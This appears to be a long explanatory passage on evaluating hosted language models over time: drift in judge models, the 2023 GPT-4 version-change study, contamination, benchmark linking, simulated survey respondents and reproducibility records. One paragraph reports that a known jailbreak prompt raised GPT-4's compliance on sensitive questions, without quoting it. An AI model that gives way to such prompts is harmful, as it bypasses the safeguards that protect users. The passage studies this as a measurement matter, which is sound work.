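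The program has to decide when a change in the gap is too large to be chance, and it checks again after every anchor. Li's method keeps these repeated checks from piling up false alarms by treating the evidence as a series of bets. The program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor, it multiplies the stake by

$$1+\lambda(g_0-g)$$

where $g$ is the current gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $g_0$ is its original average and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The program must choose $\lambda$ before it sees the next score.

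The program places ten bets that the judge has changed, one in each direction for each of five scoring criteria. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, and the program raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, so the expected value of each stake stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how often anyone checks. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 10% over the whole monitoring period.

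Suppose the judge originally agreed with people on average, so $g_0$ is 0.5, and then becomes stricter by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaling halves this difference, so $g$ falls to 0.45. With $\lambda$ set to 1 and no noise, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.05. The stake passes 100 after 95 anchors, by which time the chatbot has produced 475 new answers.

A separate monitor uses the same kind of evidence to detect a fall in the chatbot's own scores. The two monitors together lead to one of three verdicts:

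- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the program reports no change.
- If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of answers after the chatbot alarm, the program blames the judge.
- If the chatbot alarm comes and the anchor alarm does not follow within that period, the program blames the chatbot.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the chatbot's scores, and the chatbot alarm may go off first. When both alarms go off close together, the program attributes the change to the judge, even if the chatbot has also become worse. The company then has to recalibrate the judge before it can tell whether the chatbot's own performance has dropped.

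Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The program attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams, typically about 500 answers after it happened. In another experiment, the judge received stricter instructions, and in half of the 120 streams the chatbot became worse at the same time. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the program correctly detected the changed judge in 110 streams and wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in the other ten. With a waiting period of 50 answers, it was wrong in 29 streams.

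The usual alternative, repeating a conventional test on the most recent scores, gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, Li's method detected the change of model in only 50 of 60 streams, but it detected the change to stricter instructions in all 120.

Li calls the first change a "silent version bump", but it was a deliberate swap between two named models. The streams replayed stored scores for about 1,500 answers, so the 60 successes show how reliably the method detects this one replacement, not how often it would catch the changes providers actually make. A different count in the paper gives 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the swap. The experiment is also a weak test of whether the program identifies the source of a change correctly, because a more lenient judge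 cannot trigger the chatbot monitor, which responds only to falling scores. The change to stricter instructions is a better test of this.

The program needs enough anchors to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot. In a simulation with 50 anchors, rescored only once every 20 answers, it reported a change in the chatbot in 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed. The full version costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every answer, because a cheaper model scores most of them.

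The company can detect a change without human scores. The formula compares the gap now with the gap at the start, and the human scores cancel out on average, so stored scores from the old judge would reveal the same shift. The company does need human scores to tell whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one.

### When anchors mislead

Anchors measure a change in the judge only for items similar to the anchors. The new Gemma appeared 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool. For the GPT pair, the anchors underestimated the shift, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The estimate from the anchors was that 12.5% of the pair's decisions would change, but the true figure was 33%.

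Gemma's shift was 0.80 stricter for weak proposals, 0.20 more lenient for middling ones and 0.43 more lenient for strong ones, so the average shift depends on the choice of anchors. If half the anchors were weak and the rest evenly divided between middling and strong, the judge would seem 0.24 stricter on average. If half were strong and the rest evenly divided between weak and middling, it would seem 0.07 more lenient. Each average would be accurate for its own mixture. An evaluator should therefore choose anchors from the texts the judge will actually score, include the whole range of quality, and report the shift for each part of the range.

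Each new task needs its own anchors. The new Mistral gave nearly all research proposals the same score, but it separated correct computer programs from faulty ones almost as well as its predecessor. An audit that tested it only on code would have missed its failure on proposals.

The texts a judge scores can also change after the evaluator chooses the anchors. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when an unchanged judge agrees less with people because users have started asking for different things. Fixed anchors cannot reveal this, because the judge will score them exactly as before. Li notes that human labels can also become outdated if people's standards change, and recommends having people relabel the anchors from time to time. The evaluator should do this separately from a change of judge, or the effects of the new labels and the new judge will mix.

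Anchors can also leak into training data. NAEP kept its reusable questions secret because of the same danger. If a new judge has learned the anchor texts together with their human scores, it may reproduce those scores and look more accurate than it is on new material. An evaluator who calibrated the judge on these anchors would then apply too small a correction to other texts.

Zhang and Yang found some sign of earlier exposure. The new Qwen could identify the paper behind 29% of the proposals, and the old version 12%. The gap between the two versions was 0.16 standard deviations larger for proposals the model recognized. Those proposals were also older and had better reviews, so exposure may not be the cause.

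Sunkavalli tested for memorization by giving the judges the first 150 words of public essays and checking whether they continued with the original text. None did so more than expected, but a model can memorize an essay's score or general content without being able to reproduce its text. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) checks benchmark questions differently, by comparing a model's answers to the original wording with its answers to a paraphrase that tests the same skill. An evaluator could adapt this to judges by paraphrasing some of the anchors, although a judge that is sensitive to wording might score the paraphrase differently even if the original was not in its training data. Keeping the anchors private reduces the risk but does not remove it, because each check of a hosted judge sends them to the provider.

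## What does a changed score mean when the hosted model is the thing tested?

An evaluator can check a judge model for drift by having it rescore old essays. When the hosted model is the one being tested, the questions and the scoring program stay fixed, so a lasting change in the score comes from a change in the endpoint being measured rather than from instrument drift.

When a hosted model's score changes, the old and new scores may belong to two different models with the same name. A similar problem can occur in a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Suppose a panel member moves out and the new tenant answers the next questionnaire under the old member's number. The questionnaire works as well as before, but the difference between the two sets of answers doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

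Whether replacing the model spoils the comparison depends on what the researcher wants to know. The US unemployment survey samples addresses and interviews whoever lives there, because it measures the country and not particular people. A researcher studying the service that `deepseek-chat` customers receive can treat the endpoint the same way and count a replacement as a real change in that service. But to study what a particular model can do, the researcher needs the same model both times.

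An instrument that doesn't change can still give misleading scores. If two models are equally good at programming but the scoring program rejects the way one of them presents its code, their scores will differ. Measurement invariance then fails even though the instrument hasn't drifted. The best-known study of changes in a hosted model had this problem.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied, and they took the paper as proof. Zaharia said the team was not suggesting that OpenAI had done this.

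The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so it didn't catch a silent change. It showed what could happen to someone who used an alias when the provider moved the alias from one snapshot to the other.

The score fell as far as it did because all 500 test numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers instead. The March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing. The March version would list the possible divisors and then give its answer without dividing by them.

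Suppose a model calls any number prime with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the test numbers are prime. Its expected accuracy is

$$sp+(1-s)(1-p)$$

If the March version guesses "prime" 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, whatever the number, a test made up of primes gives the published scores, a fall of 95 points. A test made up of composites gives a rise of 95 points, and an even mixture gives both versions 50%.

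For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy on the expanded test fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model would get the June score by calling nearly everything composite. About two thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March.

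Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such easy cases by using only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. This explains how the March version could do well on one set of composites and terribly on the other. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but also report that it wrongly gave 4,323 as not divisible by 3. The revised result is good evidence that the March version distinguished some primes from some composites and the June version barely did, but weak evidence that either could test whether a number was prime.

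Other tasks in the study show how much GPT-4's scores depended on the form of its answers:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, answers as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Programming, extra text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions answered by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Counting happy numbers, told to reason in steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, no such instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |

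The programming test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site that checks solutions automatically. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version added formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window, and the site rejected those answers. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the paper counted this against the newer model without checking whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for the revised paper, the June version scored 18 points higher than the March one. With only 50 problems, that gain is less than two standard errors if the runs were independent, so it is only suggestive.

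On the Wikipedia task, the rise to 37.8% may reflect better formatting more than better research. The software that ran the searches expected commands in a certain format, which the March version of the model often failed to use. In one case the model found the right answer, but the software returned an error message.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that the paper measured behaviour rather than capability. Behaviour is what a model does in response to a particular prompt, and a capability is something it can do if the prompt brings it out. In their account, models acquire capabilities during pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and mostly affects behaviour. They therefore expected behaviour to vary while capabilities stayed largely the same, and found nothing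 in the paper that contradicted this. In slides for a talk that October, they said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability.

The happy-number task tests this argument better than the prime-number task does. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in short intervals. In March, telling it to reason step by step raised its score by 56.6 points, so the steps evidently helped. In June it did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 2,163.5 characters to 10.

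Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March one. This is consistent with an update that changed whether GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning but left its ability to reason intact. It doesn't prove that the ability survived. Proof would take a prompt that brought the June version back to about 84%.

Evaluators can no longer assume that an update leaves a model's capabilities unchanged just because the provider did not repeat pretraining. DeepSeek redid only the last stage of training for V4 Flash, yet the retrained model scored far above the preview of the larger V4 Pro.

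For some evaluations, behaviour is the right thing to measure. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a well-known prompt for getting around its safeguards, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. These are changes in the safety of the service, regardless of what the model was capable of saying. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a business whose program has stopped working gains little from knowing that another prompt would fix it.

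In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is misleading if it reflects the model's behaviour rather than its capability, just as it would be if a hidden intervention had lowered it. An evaluator who wants to measure capability can try several prompts on both versions of the model. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) go further and give every model the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning before testing it, to compare the models' potential. With a proprietary model, this works only if the provider sells fine-tuning for that version.

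Chen and colleagues' results do not support a general verdict either. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was getting better or worse overall.

### One respondent and no population

The usual tests of invariance compare large groups, but the March and June versions of GPT-4 are each a group of one. If the newer version does better on algebra and worse on geometry, an analyst can't tell whether geometry questions have become harder for models in general or this model has different strengths.

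Some researchers use the models on a leaderboard as a substitute for a population. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models, to separate the sources of differences in rank. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from the answers of 1,000 models. Difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99.

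That correlation doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new model family, or for a proprietary model after an update. The 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, from just 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper describes the duplication as harmless for estimating difficulty, but a random split of such a collection puts closely related models in both halves.

Comparisons between companies rely on even fewer models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined whether questions in a safety benchmark worked differently for different companies' models. It had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and it did not estimate question difficulty separately for each company because it could not show that so few models were enough. If half of each group answered a question correctly, the difference in log odds would have a standard error of about 0.74. Even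 if every model counted as an independent respondent, one company's models would have to score about 82% on a question where the other's scored 50% for the difference to be clear.

### Taking the same test again

A hosted model is easier to retest than a person because it normally retains nothing from earlier tests. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests sending each case as a separate request with no conversation history, so that earlier cases can't influence later answers. An evaluator can then ask every question 100 times in March and 100 times in September, and estimate how often the model gets each one right in each month.

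Comparing individual answers reveals changes that can cancel out in the average score. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between the two versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The share that went from right to wrong must exceed the share that went from wrong to right by 4.2 percentage points, and together they can total at most 12.2%. So up to 8.2% of the answers may have become wrong, while up to 4.0% became right.

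Some answers change between runs even when the model version stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on 1,506 opinion questions. Answers changed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, answers differed on 27% of the questions, so most of that difference did not come from noise.

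Repeating a test helps less if the endpoint changes while the test is running. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that averages settle on a stable value only if the probabilities behind the answers stay the same. If a model scores 80% in one week and 70% in the next, a test spread evenly over both weeks will give about 75%. A larger sample will estimate that average more precisely, but it won't show how the model performed in either week. When two versions are available, alternating requests between them would test them under similar conditions.

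Repeated tests can also show instability without explaining it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly tested GPT models over 18 months on the same task, predicting band gaps, an electronic property of materials. Every model's errors varied substantially. Silent updates, quantization and version swaps are possible causes, but the scores alone don't show which were responsible.

### Leaked questions

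A model that keeps no data between requests may still have been trained on the test questions. Benchmark questions and answers appear on websites, in research papers and in other people's code, and developers collect such text to train later models. Providers may also train on what users send them, including test questions.

Instrument drift also occurs here, in the form of item parameter drift. A leaked question becomes easier for models trained after the leak, so they score higher than equally able older models. The drift usually raises scores, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) warns that public benchmarks are increasingly vulnerable to inflated scores as models advance.

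To reduce the chance that models had already seen the answers, Chen and colleagues tested programming with the newest easy LeetCode problems, whose earliest public solutions dated from December 2022. Later models may well have read those solutions, so the same 50 problems would be a less trustworthy test today. An evaluator who reran them and found a higher score could not attribute the whole increase to better programming.

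Suppose a 500-question benchmark contains 100 leaked questions. The old model gets 60% on both the leaked questions and the rest. The new one also gets 60% on the other 400, but 90% on the leaked ones, so its total rises to 66%. Looking for questions that became unusually easy would reveal the leak here, but not if all 500 had leaked.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by using fresh, private questions, provided the old snapshot is still available. Suppose the old and new versions score 60% and 75% on the public benchmark, and 55% and 61% on the private questions. The new version gained 15 points on the public questions but only 6 on the private ones. The private set is somewhat harder, as the old version's scores show. In log odds, which better account for that difference in difficulty, the gains are 0.69 and 0.25.

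The larger gain suggests exposure, but doesn't prove it. The developer may have trained the new version on similar tasks without using the benchmark's questions, which could improve real skills that the private set covers less well. Searching the training data for copies would help, but outsiders can rarely do that with a proprietary model, and simple text searches miss paraphrases and translations.

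### Linking versions of a benchmark

Benchmarks need new questions as old ones leak or become too easy. Designers of exams for people link an old version to a new one through shared questions. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) adapted one such method, fixed parameter calibration, to language models.

They use a relative of the Rasch model in which a model has several abilities, collected in a list $\theta$. The probability that it answers question $i$ correctly is

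$$P(y_i=1\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{a_i\cdot\theta+d_i}}{1+e^{a_i\cdot\theta+d_i}}$$

where $a_i$ describes how strongly the question depends on each ability and $d_i$ how easy it is. The procedure has four steps:

1. A group of reference models answers the first dataset, and the program estimates $a_i$ and $d_i$ for every question.
2. The program groups similar questions and picks a representative of each group as an anchor.
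3. When a new dataset arrives, the program estimates the values for its questions while holding those of the existing anchors fixed. It then picks anchors from the new dataset too.
4. A new model answers only the anchors. The program estimates its abilities and predicts its score on the whole collection.

The usual alternative, re-estimating everything for each new dataset, moves the scale, so a model's old ability estimates can't be compared with new ones. Fixing the anchors keeps the scale in place and avoids retesting old models.

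Habba and colleagues tried the method on 395 models with six datasets, and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The predicted rankings correlated with those from the full tests at 0.94 for the six datasets and 0.98 for MMLU. Errors were much larger when the program chose as anchors the questions that best separated strong from weak models, because those questions covered only a narrow part of the test.

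These results show that a small set of questions can stand in for a large one. They are weaker evidence that scores will stay comparable over the years, because the experiment simulated time by adding existing datasets in random order. The method assumes that the anchors' values also hold for future models. If a new model has learned the anchors and answers 90% of them correctly, but would answer only 70% of the other questions correctly, the program will overestimate its score on the whole collection. Using the same few questions for years makes this more likely, unless they stay private.

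The anchors also have to suit the new model's level. A model that answers every anchor correctly could be slightly or vastly better than the reference models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) searches for questions that the new model gets right about half the time, then has the reference models answer them to place those questions on the old scale. This doesn't work well if the new questions are so hard that all the reference models fail.

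For the six datasets, Habba and colleagues got unstable results with 25 reference models and reliable ones with about 100. An average error of 2 to 3 points is also too large for checking a minor update to one endpoint. If the old questions are still sound, the evaluator should run all of them again.

Models offer a kind of anchor that testers of people lack. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that every model can answer every question, so models can link different parts of a benchmark. Students can rarely answer that many questions, and they learn between tests, whereas a downloaded model does not change. An evaluator can run a few downloaded models alongside the hosted one each time. If their scores change, something in the test software or its settings has changed. If only the hosted model's score changes, the cause is probably the endpoint. Downloaded models cannot reveal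 leaked test questions, however, because they learn nothing from text published after their training.

### Models as simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use hosted models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and treat the answers as data about public opinion. This makes the model an instrument for measuring what real people think. When the provider replaces the model, the researcher has instrument drift, meaning that the answers can change even if public opinion has not.

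Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, observed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They based simulated people on real respondents to the American National Election Study and had the model answer as each one, rating groups such as Democrats, Muslims and Christians from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). To test stability, they ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the default model on 25 June, between the last two runs.

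They fitted a straight line to predict the later ratings from those of April. With $x$ as the April rating, the results were

$$\text{June}=4.6+0.93x\qquad\text{July}=19+0.75x$$

Identical ratings would give a slope of 1. Noise alone pulls the slope below 1, because an extreme rating in one run tends to be less extreme in the next. The June slope was statistically indistinguishable from what resampling the April data produced, so noise can explain it. The July line was much flatter, with an April rating of 10 corresponding to 26.5 in July and one of 90 to 86.5, so a gap of 80 points shrank to 60.

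Each prompt described the same people living in 2019, so the difference between these answers did not reflect a change in opinion. A researcher who took them at face value would wrongly conclude that Americans had become much less hostile to one another in three months. Bisbee and colleagues could not determine what OpenAI had altered. The older version was available only until September 2023, so later researchers could not rerun it.

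An update can also make the model stop answering many questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of Chen and colleagues' opinion questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. The questions it still answered are unlikely to be typical of the rest, a problem that would also arise with a human panel that lost so many of its answers.

Asking a model the same question many times is not equivalent to surveying many people. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of simulated respondents, tested 31 models by having each answer a question 20 times while simulating each of 30 real people. One model chose the answer 2 in 552 of 560 attempts. Its average of 1.99 was close to the human average of 2.07, but its averages for different people had a standard deviation of only 0.07, compared with 0.83 among the humans.

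Some newer models answer very consistently when given the same prompt again. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers submitted the same profiles ten times. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on two vaccine questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. High agreement on one date is not evidence that the next version will be consistent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, concludes that evidence of reliability "expires with each new version".

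Not every update has a visible effect. The same review cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable across two versions over about four months. Researchers can't know in advance which questionnaires will give stable scores. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version of each model.

Stable answers could also be wrong. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pinning the model version would make such a survey easier to repeat but would not remove those errors.

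## Can a published evaluation be run again, and what must it record?

Repeating a published evaluation requires access to the model it used. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) counted how many language technology papers relied on a model that is no longer available. They used a language model to list every model run in 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. The lists were 94.6% accurate in a sample of 100 papers that they checked by hand.

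Of these papers, 20,575 used a proprietary model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The team compared the model names with the companies' retirement notices to find each model's status on 24 June 2026:

| Proprietary models in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

A model is deprecated once its provider announces its retirement, so many of the deprecated models still worked. A paper that compares ten models counts as affected if even one is no longer available. For about a third of the papers, nobody could repeat the whole experiment through an official endpoint, but far fewer papers had lost every proprietary model they used.

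### Papers that do not name a version

Only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of proprietary models gave an exact snapshot. For another 58%, which gave a name such as "GPT-4", the team used the model family's retirement dates because providers usually retire a whole family at once. It could not match any date to the remaining 28%, which were often just product names such as "ChatGPT".

Dong and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, since the papers they could not date may also depend on retired models. But applying a family's dates can make the figures too high. When the team counted, OpenAI had announced the retirement of the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o but not of the August or November ones, so a paper that mentions only "GPT-4o" may not have used a deprecated model. The team does not explain which date it gave such names. Even if it wrongly counted all 6,502 papers that mention some version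 of GPT-4o as deprecated, and none of them used another deprecated model, the share would still be 40%.

The figure for models already shut down is less certain because 6,513 papers used GPT-4. OpenAI shut down the first GPT-4 snapshot in March 2026, but the June 2023 snapshot was still running when the team counted. This uncertainty may no longer matter, because OpenAI planned to shut down the last GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots on the team's list by 23 October 2026. If it did, every paper that used either model depends on a model that is no longer available.

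### Why reruns fail even when the model is available

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to rerun software engineering studies from two conferences held in 2024. Dong and colleagues cite them as finding that none of 85 studies using OpenAI models could be fully reproduced. In fact, only 69 of the 85 used OpenAI models, and the team could run just five:

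| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experimented with a language model | 85 |
| Used an OpenAI model | 69 |
| Seemed to supply complete code and data | 18 |
| Had code that the team could run | 5 |
| Gave partly the same results | 2 |
| Gave fully the same results | 0 |

Most of the papers dropped out for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied materials too incomplete to repair. Among the 18 that looked promising, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of supporting software, each affecting six papers, while withdrawn models affected five.

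Three of those five were among the 13 papers whose code the team could not run. Two of the three also had faulty code, and the other relied on an outdated external interface. Keeping the old models available therefore probably would not have made any of the 13 run. An official badge for reusable materials did not help much either, since about half of the papers that had earned one failed to meet its requirements a year later. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, similarly concluded from 640 papers that badges often show that materials exist but do not guarantee that they work.

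Angermeir and colleagues repeated the five working studies up to 30 times each and checked whether the published numbers fell within the middle 95% of the new results. In one study, GPT-4 had translated Python programs into other languages with a success rate of 79.9%, but the new runs gave 46% to 55%. The original paper did not specify which GPT-4 model was used, and the team had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, so a different model, different software or both could explain the drop.

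Another study found that adding certain information to prompts helped models summarize code. In the rerun, the method still helped slightly with Java but made summaries of Python and PHP worse. This affects both the study's scores and its advice about which prompts to use.

The team's check is easier to pass when results are noisy. In a study of whether GPT-3.5 could spot security flaws, precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% in the new runs. The published 75.2% passed, but many very different numbers would have passed too. In a study of software that interprets computer logs, a published score of 0.955 failed because the new scores were all slightly higher, at 0.966 or above. Readers could better judge which of these differences matter if the original authors had reported how much their results varied.

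### An evaluation that lasted ten weeks

Open-weight models can also become unavailable if the evaluator relies on a company to host them. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, then checked whether repeated requests produced the same list. He sent all the requests to one commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the paper, including four of the eight in its main ranking. It withdrew three of the ten on 16 June, five days after the measurements ended.

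Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so he could still test his conclusions in ways that summary scores alone would not have allowed. When he repeatedly resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the first-place model stayed first in only 68%. Two reasonable ways of combining repeated measurements also gave different results for four of the eight models.

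The saved outputs were not enough to check every claim. An earlier version of the study had described models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that his program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded slow answers as connection failures, which probably explains the result. By then the host had retired the models, so he could not confirm the cause and withdrew the claim.

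### What the checklists leave out

Several groups have published checklists to make such problems less common. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) introduced one called GUIDE-LLM in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Experts rated possible items in one round and voted on them in another, and the checklist includes the 14 items that more than two thirds of the 80 voters supported. Among them are the exact model version, the date and method of access, the settings, the prompts and the code.

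Dong and colleagues' checklist includes many of the same items but adds two that they found in neither GUIDE-LLM nor three conference checklists. Authors should report whether the provider has scheduled the model's retirement, and explain how others can check the results after the model is retired. For the second item, authors can release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible.

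Neither checklist requires raw outputs. Dong and colleagues make them one option among three, while *GUIDE-LLM* lists conversation transcripts as optional because they did not get enough votes. Sarkar's experience is a good argument for requiring raw outputs whenever privacy and safety allow. Neither checklist includes anchor results, which would show whether the scoring had changed.

A completed checklist doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the study. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* includes a completed GUIDE-LLM checklist, gives the model identifiers and access dates, and notes that API aliases may change. This warns readers of the risk but does not give them a way to recover the original model.

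### A specimen record

The record below is invented. It describes an evaluation in which one hosted model answers questions about tenancy law and another marks the answers. The two models need separate columns because they may come from different companies and change on different dates.

| Item | Tested model | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer 300 questions | Mark each answer from 0 to 10 |
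| Name requested | `north-2-2026-08-20` | `assessor-large` (alias; no snapshot available) |
| Name returned | Same name every time | `assessor-large-0905` every time |
| Access route | Developer's API, European region, separate requests | Cloud company's API, US region, separate requests |
| Dates | 6–8 October 2026; time saved for each request | 9 October 2026; time saved for each request |
| Settings | Temperature 1; high reasoning effort; 4,000-token limit; 10-minute timeout | Temperature 0; 500-token limit; 2-minute timeout |
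| Prompts and tools | No system prompt or tools; full prompts in archive | No tools; marking instructions in archive |
| Repeated runs | Five answers per question, 1,500 in total | One mark per answer; 100 answers marked five times |
| Failures | 9 refusals, given 0; 4 timeouts, retried once | 6 unreadable replies, retried once |
| Results | Average mark 7.1; run averages from 7.0 to 7.2 | Repeat marks differed by 0.3 on average |
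| Anchor results | Downloaded model took the test on 6 and 8 October; average 5.2 both times | 60 stored answers marked before and after the main test; average 6.4 both times |
| Retirement | Not before August 2027, according to provider's page on 6 October | No date announced |
| After retirement | All 1,500 answers in archive; no new answers possible | All marks and 60 anchor answers in archive; a new judge can mark them |

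Some of these details matter only when something goes wrong. An evaluator who had saved request times and access routes could have worked out which results Anthropic's 2025 routing fault might have affected. If Sarkar had recorded timeouts separately from connection failures, he would probably have noticed his mistake while the models were still available.

Suppose both models in the specimen are no longer available by 2028, and a researcher wants to know whether a new model is better at tenancy law. A new judge gives the new model an average of 6.8 and the 1,500 stored answers an average of 6.5. The new model therefore scores 0.3 points higher on these questions, though the researcher still has to check whether the difference is larger than the noise. Comparing the 6.8 with the published 7.1 would make the new model look worse, because the original judge gave the stored answers higher marks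 than the new judge does.

The stored answers cannot show how North 2 would have handled a question it was not asked in 2026, or whether a better prompt would have improved its answers. A lost judge model is therefore easier to replace than a lost tested model. Dong and colleagues did not record what each model was used for, so their figures do not show how many papers have lost a judge and how many have lost a tested model.

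Keeping such a record takes work, but a program can do much of it by saving every request and response, along with the time and the model name returned. Publishing the outputs is harder if they contain personal information or, in a test of dangerous capabilities, instructions that could help someone cause harm. In that case, the evaluator can publish the scores, keep the full archive private, and give other researchers controlled access to it.

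### What each record can support

A less complete record can still be useful if the authors limit their claims. Michaelov and colleagues distinguish existence proofs, which show that a system did something at least once, from broader claims about how well a model performs and why. Their distinction can be extended to the kinds of record a hosted evaluation might leave:

| Claim | Invented example | Evidence needed |
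|---|---|---|
| Something happened | North 2 made up a court ruling on 6 October | The request, the full output and the date |
| A service had a certain score | North 2 averaged 7.1 on 6–8 October | All outputs, the access route, settings, repeated runs and failures |
| One service did better than another | North 2 beat a rival that week | The same evidence for both, from the same period and the same judge |
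| A service changed | North 2's average fell between October and March | Comparable results from both dates, and anchors showing that the scoring stayed the same |
| A snapshot has a certain ability | The August snapshot can answer most tenancy questions | An exact identifier, varied prompts and questions, and assurance that the rest of the system stays fixed |
| The weights have a certain property | The weights produce this behaviour without any outside filter | The weights, run with known software and settings |

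A finding that a model did something, such as give a user dangerous instructions, remains true even if the endpoint changes the next day. A claim that a model *cannot* do something is much harder to support. It requires varied prompts and repeated attempts, and the evaluator of a proprietary model usually cannot rule out a hidden intervention.

Whether results support a claim can depend on how it is worded. Chen and colleagues' 2023 results did not support the claim "GPT-4 cannot recognize prime numbers," which is about the model's ability. They did support the claim "The June 2023 snapshot called almost every number composite when given this prompt," which describes what they observed and remains true now that GPT-4 has changed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise advises researchers to separate observed performance from inferred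 competence.

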